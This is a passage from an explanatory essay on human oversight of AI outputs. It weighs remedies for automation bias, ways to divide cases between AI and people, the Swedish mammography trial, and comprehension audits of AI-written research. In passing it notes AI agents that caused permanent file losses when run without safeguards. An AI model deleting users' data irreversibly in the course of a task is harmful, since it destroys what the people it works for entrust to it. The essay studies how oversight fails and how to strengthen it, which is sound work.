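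The ten minutes took up about a ninth of the experiment. For many reviewers, doing some cases by hand would take a much larger share of their time, because writing a report takes far longer than checking one. Suppose a case takes an hour by hand and five minutes to review. A reviewer who does one case in 20 herself needs 155 minutes for the 20 cases instead of 100. The extra time might still be worth it to keep her skills, but an employer who bought the AI to save time is unlikely to accept it without evidence that she catches more errors.

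There is hardly any evidence on whether manual work prevents deskilling over months. The 1996 experiment covered only 90 minutes of work, so it tested attention instead. A newer study also suggests that manual work helps, but it compared different amounts of automation. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) found that when automation did less of the work in simulated air traffic control, people were faster to resolve the conflicts it missed. This supports leaving people part of the task, but doesn't show how often they need to do all of it.

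### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

In cognitive forcing, reviewers record their own answer before seeing the AI's, which is meant to prevent anchoring. If a doctor's diagnosis differs from the AI's, she also knows that at least one of the diagnoses is wrong.

Early results on cognitive forcing conflicted. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that it did not reduce diagnostic errors in a 2014 trial with medical students, though that trial was about the students' own reasoning, not AI advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) then reported that forcing can reduce overreliance on AI. Xu's experiment with skin conditions also seemed to support forcing, since people deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer first.

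In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) summarises a more discouraging randomised study, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

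Requiring one group of physicians to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer did not improve their performance. In the final block, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. The AI was wrong in every case in that block, so these figures are also the share of its errors that each group rejected.

The study doesn't establish that forcing does harm. Neely gives no margin of error for the 13-point gap. If the groups were the same size and individual scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 point in favour of forcing to 27 points against it. The final block was also unusual. Few AI systems go from mostly right to always wrong, and the researchers had deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard and saw. More than a third of the physicians were still in training, and the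 researchers call the results initial evidence.

Forcing could still fail to help. Suppose a physician working alone classifies 70% of the sounds correctly, and each sound has two possible classifications. An AI that is always wrong will contradict her every time she is right. If she gives way in a quarter of these cases, her accuracy falls to about 52%, even though she wrote down her own answer first. Forcing shows her that she and the AI disagree, but she still has to decide which answer to believe.

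A reviewer who must answer before seeing the AI's answer has to do the whole job herself on every case, which removes most of the time the AI was meant to save. This requirement therefore makes most sense where the judgement is quick, as with many scans, or where the employer applies it to a sample of cases to measure how much the AI sways people. No one has tested whether reviewers keep making a serious first attempt for months or start entering any plausible answer to get to the AI's.

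A related change is to make reviewers point to the most suspicious item before they can approve anything. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people picked the item that most resembled a target, instead of saying whether a target was present. They missed no more targets when targets were rare than when they were common, but they also picked a non-target item in every display without a target. When other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had picked was a target, people again missed more targets when targets were rare. A reviewer who has to mark the weakest sentence in each AI-written report might therefore look in the right place and still approve the report.

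### Warnings about particular cases

A warning about a specific output can show the reviewer where to spend her time, unlike a general reminder that AI makes mistakes. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. The team had used a similar design in an earlier trial.

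This time, one group also received a *nudge*, a cue meant to steer behaviour without restricting choice. Physicians in this group learned how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test. They also saw an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on the average assessment of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

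That is the most relevant result for people who review language models' answers, though the interval includes effects too small to matter much. The trial tested both parts together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light probably did more than direct the physicians' attention, because it also showed them three other models' assessments of the recommendation. Some of the gain may therefore have come from those assessments rather than from better checking by the physicians.

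The light is easy to produce, but it would help less in ordinary work than in a trial. Suppose it turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. In a trial where half of the recommendations are wrong, eight out of nine red lights would mark a real error. If only 1% are wrong, about one in 13 would. Physicians would probably start to ignore the light, as they ignore many drug alerts.

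A green light on a wrong recommendation could also do harm, because the physician would have two reasons to trust the error. Wrong recommendations would get a green light most often if the other models made the same mistakes as ChatGPT. Six cases are too few to show whether physicians would start to trust the green light too much or tire of the red one.

### Explanations

An explanation should help a reviewer if she can check its steps against the evidence. For example, if an AI grader took off two points because a student's program never ends, the lecturer can test this claim by running the program.

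The evidence that explanations help reviewers is poor for cases where the AI is wrong. Dovetail's *Avoiding the moral crumple zone* describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately biased a diagnostic tool and asked hundreds of clinicians to use it to diagnose the cause of patients' acute breathing problems. The biased tool lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11 points even when it gave explanations.

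In Xu's experiment, explanations improved laypeople's decisions by 13% when the AI was right and worsened them by 21% when it was wrong. If both figures start from the same baseline, explanations helped laypeople overall only if the AI was right more than 62% of the time (21/34). Most systems in use are more accurate than that, so a company that measures overall accuracy will often find that explanations help. But a reviewer's job is to catch wrong outputs, and the explanations misled laypeople, though not physicians, when the AI was wrong.

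Reviewers may benefit more from learning about the system than from reading its reasons for each answer. Explanations take time to read, and it is unclear whether people read them as critically on the thousandth case as on the first. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, graders found it more satisfying to use their knowledge of the AI's weaknesses to look for wrongly awarded points than to check every answer. Faas and colleagues did not measure whether this caught more errors. Such knowledge can also go out of date when the company updates the model.

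### Breaks and rotation

Breaks reliably help people who watch for brief signals, as Mackworth's and Jenkins's experiments showed. If people rest every other half-hour, watching one screen continuously takes two people's time, unless they do other useful work in between. Jenkins's 30-second pauses every five minutes take up only about a tenth of the time. People presumably have to keep taking breaks to keep the benefit.

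Breaks would probably also help a reviewer at a desk on a long day, but it's unclear how much. Becker and colleagues suggest that planting errors throughout the work could show when a reviewer's performance dips and she needs a rest. That would take many planted errors, because a few extra misses could easily be chance.

There is little direct evidence on rotating reviewers between tasks. Rotation would make the work less monotonous, and if one of the tasks was to do cases by hand, it would also keep skills in use. Letting reviewers choose what they work on is riskier. Some of the graders in the workshops preferred to concentrate on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which might have kept them motivated but would have left the harder answers unchecked.

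### Reminders to pay attention

Cars with partial automation remind drivers to pay attention when they seem distracted. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study of 14 first-time users of such a system, who each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, the car measured attention only by the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a message and a flashing light. If the driver still didn't respond, it added louder and more urgent alarms, and finally slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip.

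Over about 12,000 miles, the drivers set off 3,858 warnings, or roughly one every three miles. They usually responded within three seconds by nudging the wheel. Only 72 warnings escalated. Of these, 16 ended in a lockout, and one driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts. About half of the warnings came when drivers already had at least one hand on the wheel, so they often had to prove they were holding it.

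Between the first week and the fourth, the number of first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the number of escalations fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before they had to touch the wheel. In the seconds around each reminder, they more often looked away from the road, took both hands off the wheel and did other things. A manager who looked only at escalations would have wrongly concluded that the drivers had become more attentive.

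The study had no group without reminders, so the drivers might have been even less attentive without them. It also didn't measure whether anyone missed a hazard. But it clearly shows that people can learn to satisfy a reminder without paying attention. An office could easily repeat the mistake with a box labelled "Have you checked this output?" or a button that stays grey for 20 seconds. Becker and colleagues list several similar measures that failed in search experiments. The prevalence effect persisted when people were forced to wait before answering, and when an eye tracker was used to show them which parts of the image they had not looked at. Filming people improved their detection overall, but they still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare.

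A better reminder would ask reviewers for something they could supply only by examining the output, such as the line in the patient's record that supports the AI's diagnosis. Reviewers could still find ways around it, so an employer would have to test it on outputs with known errors before relying on it.

### How strong the evidence is

The table ranks these remedies by the strength of the evidence that they help people catch more errors, so a modest benefit found in several experiments ranks above a large one found in a single small group. Breaks would rank higher for people who monitor systems as they run.

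| Rank | Remedy | Best evidence | Effect | Main cost | How long the benefit is known to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planted errors | Several search experiments, mainly with students, and a comparison of airports | About a fifth to a quarter fewer misses, for errors like the planted ones | Extra items to review and realistic errors to write | Into the next part of an experiment |
| 2 | Experience of failure | Two small experiments with students | 18% instead of 80% overlooked the first missed alarm; 4.5% instead of 20.4% accepted wrong advice | A short training session | Up to two hours, perhaps less for wrong advice |
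| 3 | Warnings about particular cases | One randomised trial with 72 physicians | Scores 7.6 points higher | False warnings when errors are rare | Six cases |
| 4 | Breaks | Older experiments on watching for brief signals | Partial to full recovery of detection | Lost time or a second person | Until attention fades again |
| 5 | Return to manual work | One flight-simulator experiment | Better monitoring | Slow work by hand | Within 90 minutes |
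| 6 | Judging first | Conflicting experiments, the latest with 48 physicians | Less overreliance in some, no benefit in others | A full judgement on every case | Unknown |
| 7 | Explanations | Conflicting experiments | Help when the AI is right, but can mislead when it is wrong | Reading time | Unknown |
| 8 | Attention reminders | 14 drivers, with no comparison group | Fewer escalated warnings, but no sign of better attention | Frequent interruptions | Drivers learned to get around them within a month |

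## When is it better to change what people review?

Planted errors, breaks and warnings may help a reviewer catch more errors, but she still has to judge every output. Suppose an office uses AI to process 10,000 benefit claims a month and has 28 hours to review the outputs. That allows ten seconds for each one, which is too little time to check a claim. If she spends half an hour on each instead, she can review only 56 and leaves 9,944 unread. Her employer then has to decide which outputs she should review and how to limit the harm from errors in the rest.

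### Plans, exceptions and samples

A developer can approve an AI agent's plan instead of each step. She might read one page listing the database tables the agent will change, rather than 200 separate commands. This protects her only if the agent follows the plan, so the software around the agent should block any action outside the plan or send it to her for approval.

*Escalation* sends a case to a person when the stakes are high or the system's confidence is low. A bank might let software settle refunds of up to $50 and pass larger ones to an employee. Gaube and colleagues describe an arrangement in which an operator monitors individual outputs and a domain expert reviews the borderline cases.

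An *automated check* can approve routine outputs, block clear violations and leave the exceptions to people. Anthropic's classifier, which blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did, works this way. The check can also be much simpler, such as a spending limit or a test that runs the code.

In a *random audit*, a person thoroughly examines a random sample of outputs, often after they have taken effect. If 5% of outputs are wrong, an auditor who examines 56 has a 94% chance of seeing at least one error. If 1% are wrong, the chance is 43%. Audits therefore reveal common faults more reliably than rare ones. Looking at many outputs together can also expose a fault that no single output reveals. Each rejection of a woman's job application may look reasonable, while the totals show that the software rejects women more often than equally qualified men.

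An organisation can also make errors reversible. An agent can work on a copy of the files, and a welfare office can keep paying a claimant until his appeal is over. If a computer keeps deleted files for 30 days and owners notice 90% of wrong deletions in that time, they can recover those files. Few reviewers would catch that many errors, and this safeguard blocks no correct deletions. It fails when nobody notices the error in time or when the harm is immediate, as with a leaked password. Zhong and colleagues collected reports that include permanent file losses, which suggests that some people run agents without such protection.

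### Which cases should a person decide?

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) developed a rule for dividing cases between AI and people and tested it on fact-checking. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment began in 2024, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates using known answers so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely to be true were true.

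Call the AI's estimate x. An AI that decides alone answers "true" if x is above one half and "false" if it is below, so it is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). Call the share of statements that people get right after seeing the estimate V(x). To get as many correct answers as possible, the designer should automate a case if

V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

and otherwise give it to a person. The designer doesn't need to know why people make mistakes, because V(x) already reflects their knowledge, biases and effort. The rule does assume that people's accuracy depends only on the estimate they see, and not on how the designer selected the cases.

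In the first experiment, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and always saw the AI's estimate. The table shows three points on the resulting curve.

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | AI alone is right | Person who sees the estimate is right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

People did better than the AI when its estimate was between 33% and 69%, and worse when it was more confident. They lost accuracy on the confident cases mainly because they overrated their own information. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true.

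They also made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement with an estimate of 100% than on one with an estimate of 50%. Even so, what they found out for themselves was almost the same quality overall as what people found out without seeing the estimates. It was noticeably worse only where the AI was confident that a statement was false.

A second experiment compared several ways of dividing the work. The times are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw.

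| Arrangement | Correct answers | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | None |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without AI | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

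Dividing the cases between people and the AI produced the most correct answers with less than half the human work. Showing people the AI's estimate for their cases added only 0.2 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. An employer worried about anchoring could therefore hide the estimate with little loss of accuracy. Having a person make every decision, even with the AI's help, lowered accuracy by 2.6 points.

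The rule treats all errors as equally harmful and people's time as free. An employer who wants to account for both should send a case to a person if

(AI's chance of error − person's chance of error) × harm from an error > cost of the review

Suppose reviewing a benefit claim costs $10 and lowers the chance of a wrong decision from 5% to 3%. The review is worthwhile if a wrong decision does more than $500 worth of harm. Software could then settle a $40 travel claim, while an official decides whether to stop someone's rent support. But high stakes justify involving a person only if she improves the decision. In the first experiment, people raised the chance of error from 19% to 21% on statements with an estimate of 81%, so giving them the most important of those statements to review would have done harm.

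The best division of work between people and AI changes as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, by assuming that people would respond to its estimates as they had to GPT-4o's. With web access, the newer model was right 86.4% of the time on its own. The rule would still give people 13.9% of the statements, but this would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point. If people decided everything with the model's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The model's true accuracy may be higher, because when the researchers rechecked 20 of its apparent errors, the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

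These participants were amateurs, and a caseworker or radiologist may have information the AI lacks, so an employer would have to measure V(x) with its own staff on cases with known answers. This fits Green's proposal that agencies should show oversight works before they adopt a system.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in Sweden tested dividing cases by risk. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the country's screening programme. Researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to AI-supported reading, in which software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk scans. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*,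 about 90% of the scans in the AI-supported group went to a single reader.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results, including *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* gives the underlying counts, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the detection rates and the change in workload.

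| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who got a clear result | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

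Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 12% reduction in interval cancers. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial doesn't show that AI support reduced them. The trial narrowly met its aim, which was to show that they did not rise by more than 20%.

AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been found at the next screening or afterwards, or might never have caused harm. Finding them early may still save lives, since most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. But the rise in the share of cancers found, from 73.8% to 80.5%, overstates the reduction in dangerous cancers missed.

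The redesigned review still produced impressive results. Most scans lost their second reader, radiologists did 44% less reading, and patients were no worse off on the main measures. The trial can't separate the effect of dividing the scans from the effect of marking suspicious areas. It also provides no evidence for clearing low-risk scans automatically, because a radiologist read every one. The trial used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists, according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*. Screening programmes in Denmark and Germany also found more cancers with AI support, but those comparisons were not randomised.

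The division also changed how common cancer was among the scans each radiologist read. In a Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the software version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of cancers found at screening. If the same was true in Sweden, screening found cancer in about one in 18 of the scans read by two radiologists, compared with one in 1,100 of the others. People miss fewer targets when targets are common, so the pairs of readers had an advantage. Radiologists reading alone saw cancer even less often than usual, and may have become more likely to miss it.

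### Testing whether people understand AI-written research

AI writes at least three quarters of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, by the companies' own accounts. People who approve this code may no longer understand what they are building. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". In the open-source AI projects it examined, human reviewers were writing fewer comments per line of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for code with traces of AI use, and to 46% for other code. Reviewers may be paying less attention, or the code may need fewer comments.

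The paper proposes *comprehension audits*, which test the people instead of the code. Independent auditors choose and study a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change in how the company trains a model. They then question the team responsible, at short notice so that nobody can cram, in a session of perhaps 90 minutes. The team must explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to produce answers. Each important aspect needs at least one person who understands it, but nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because often no one in the field can.

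A team could pass, pass on condition that it fills a gap, or fail. If it failed, the company would have to pause the release and internal use of every system that depends on the team's work until the team showed that it understood that work. If it failed repeatedly, its authority to release anything would be suspended, and the company would have to withdraw affected versions. Teams could appeal to a review board. The results would not affect anyone's performance review, to avoid scapegoating.

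A small random sample is enough to notice a widespread problem. If a quarter of all work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. Measuring how common the problem is takes more audits than noticing it. If four of 17 teams fail, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 50%.

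No company has tried the idea yet. Passing an audit would not prove that a team catches errors, because a researcher can understand a program well and still overlook the faulty line. The audits seem better suited to preventing the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, since people who may have to explain their work have a reason to keep reading it. The audits require auditors who are nearly as expert as the researchers and are free to fail a company that may be paying them.

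### When the system doesn't know it is wrong

Sending people only the outputs a system is uncertain about depends on the system being less confident when it is wrong. Even a system whose confidence is accurate on average will make some confident mistakes. In the fact-checking experiment, if people were right about 64% of the time on the uncertain statements, roughly a third of the remaining errors were in statements that no person reviewed.

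Mammography has the same problem. In the Norwegian study, only 45% of interval cancers had the top score, so MASAI's rule would have sent most of them to a single reader. A newer version of the software improved mainly at recognising cancers that radiologists already caught. It gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to no larger a share of interval cancers.

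However, radiologists had missed those interval cancers too, and some may not have been visible yet, so a second person looking at the same image wouldn't necessarily have helped. A different test might have. *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026) describes Swedish research in which AI identified women with a raised risk of a missed cancer after a normal mammogram. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) finds more tumours but is too expensive to offer to everyone, so a hospital could reserve it for this group.

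Another arrangement is for radiologists to read scans without seeing the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial in which two radiologists read each scan this way. If the AI's score was above a set level, the scan went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This avoids anchoring and can catch what both radiologists missed, but it saves no reading time.

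Employers can also escalate cases for reasons that don't depend on the system's confidence, such as the size of a payment or whether an action deletes data. And they can audit a random sample of the confident cases. If software reports 99% confidence in each of 300 decisions, an auditor should find about three errors. If she finds 12, the software is overconfident, and more of its cases should go to people.

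Automated checkers can share the faults of the system they check, especially if both learned from similar data. A second checker adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. *Comprehension Audits* argues that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone has proved that AI review is adequate. Requiring proof is reasonable where an error could be catastrophic, but human review has rarely been proved adequate either. An employer should compare people and automated checkers on the same known errors.

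Checkers that work in different ways are less likely to fail together. If a program looks up whether a cited article exists, its result doesn't depend on how plausible an invented title sounds. Automated checkers are also much easier to test than people. A company can run one on 10,000 planted errors overnight, whereas a human reviewer would need weeks and might learn to recognise the planted ones.

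### Keeping discretion and appeal

An accurate system can still treat someone unfairly if no person sees his case. The case of the claimant who missed a deadline because he was in hospital looks like a clear refusal, so software would refuse him with high confidence. Under Agarwal and colleagues' rule, this would be a correct decision, because V(x) measures only whether people reach the official answer and gives no credit for a justified exception.

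A welfare office can reduce routine approval by letting software grant clear claims while an official decides every refusal. In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR may already require a similar arrangement. But Cigna's system also automatically paid claims that matched its criteria and sent the rest to doctors, who reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each. Automating the clear cases frees up time, but it helps the people in the remaining cases only if the employer lets reviewers spend some of that time on them.

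The office could instead automate refusals and rely on appeals, which costs less because officials read only the contested files. Claimants who don't know they can appeal, or are too ill to, would get no human decision. Random audits can reach some of them. An official who reads 50 randomly chosen refusals each month, and has the authority to reverse them, will find some people who had good grounds for an exception but never asked for one.
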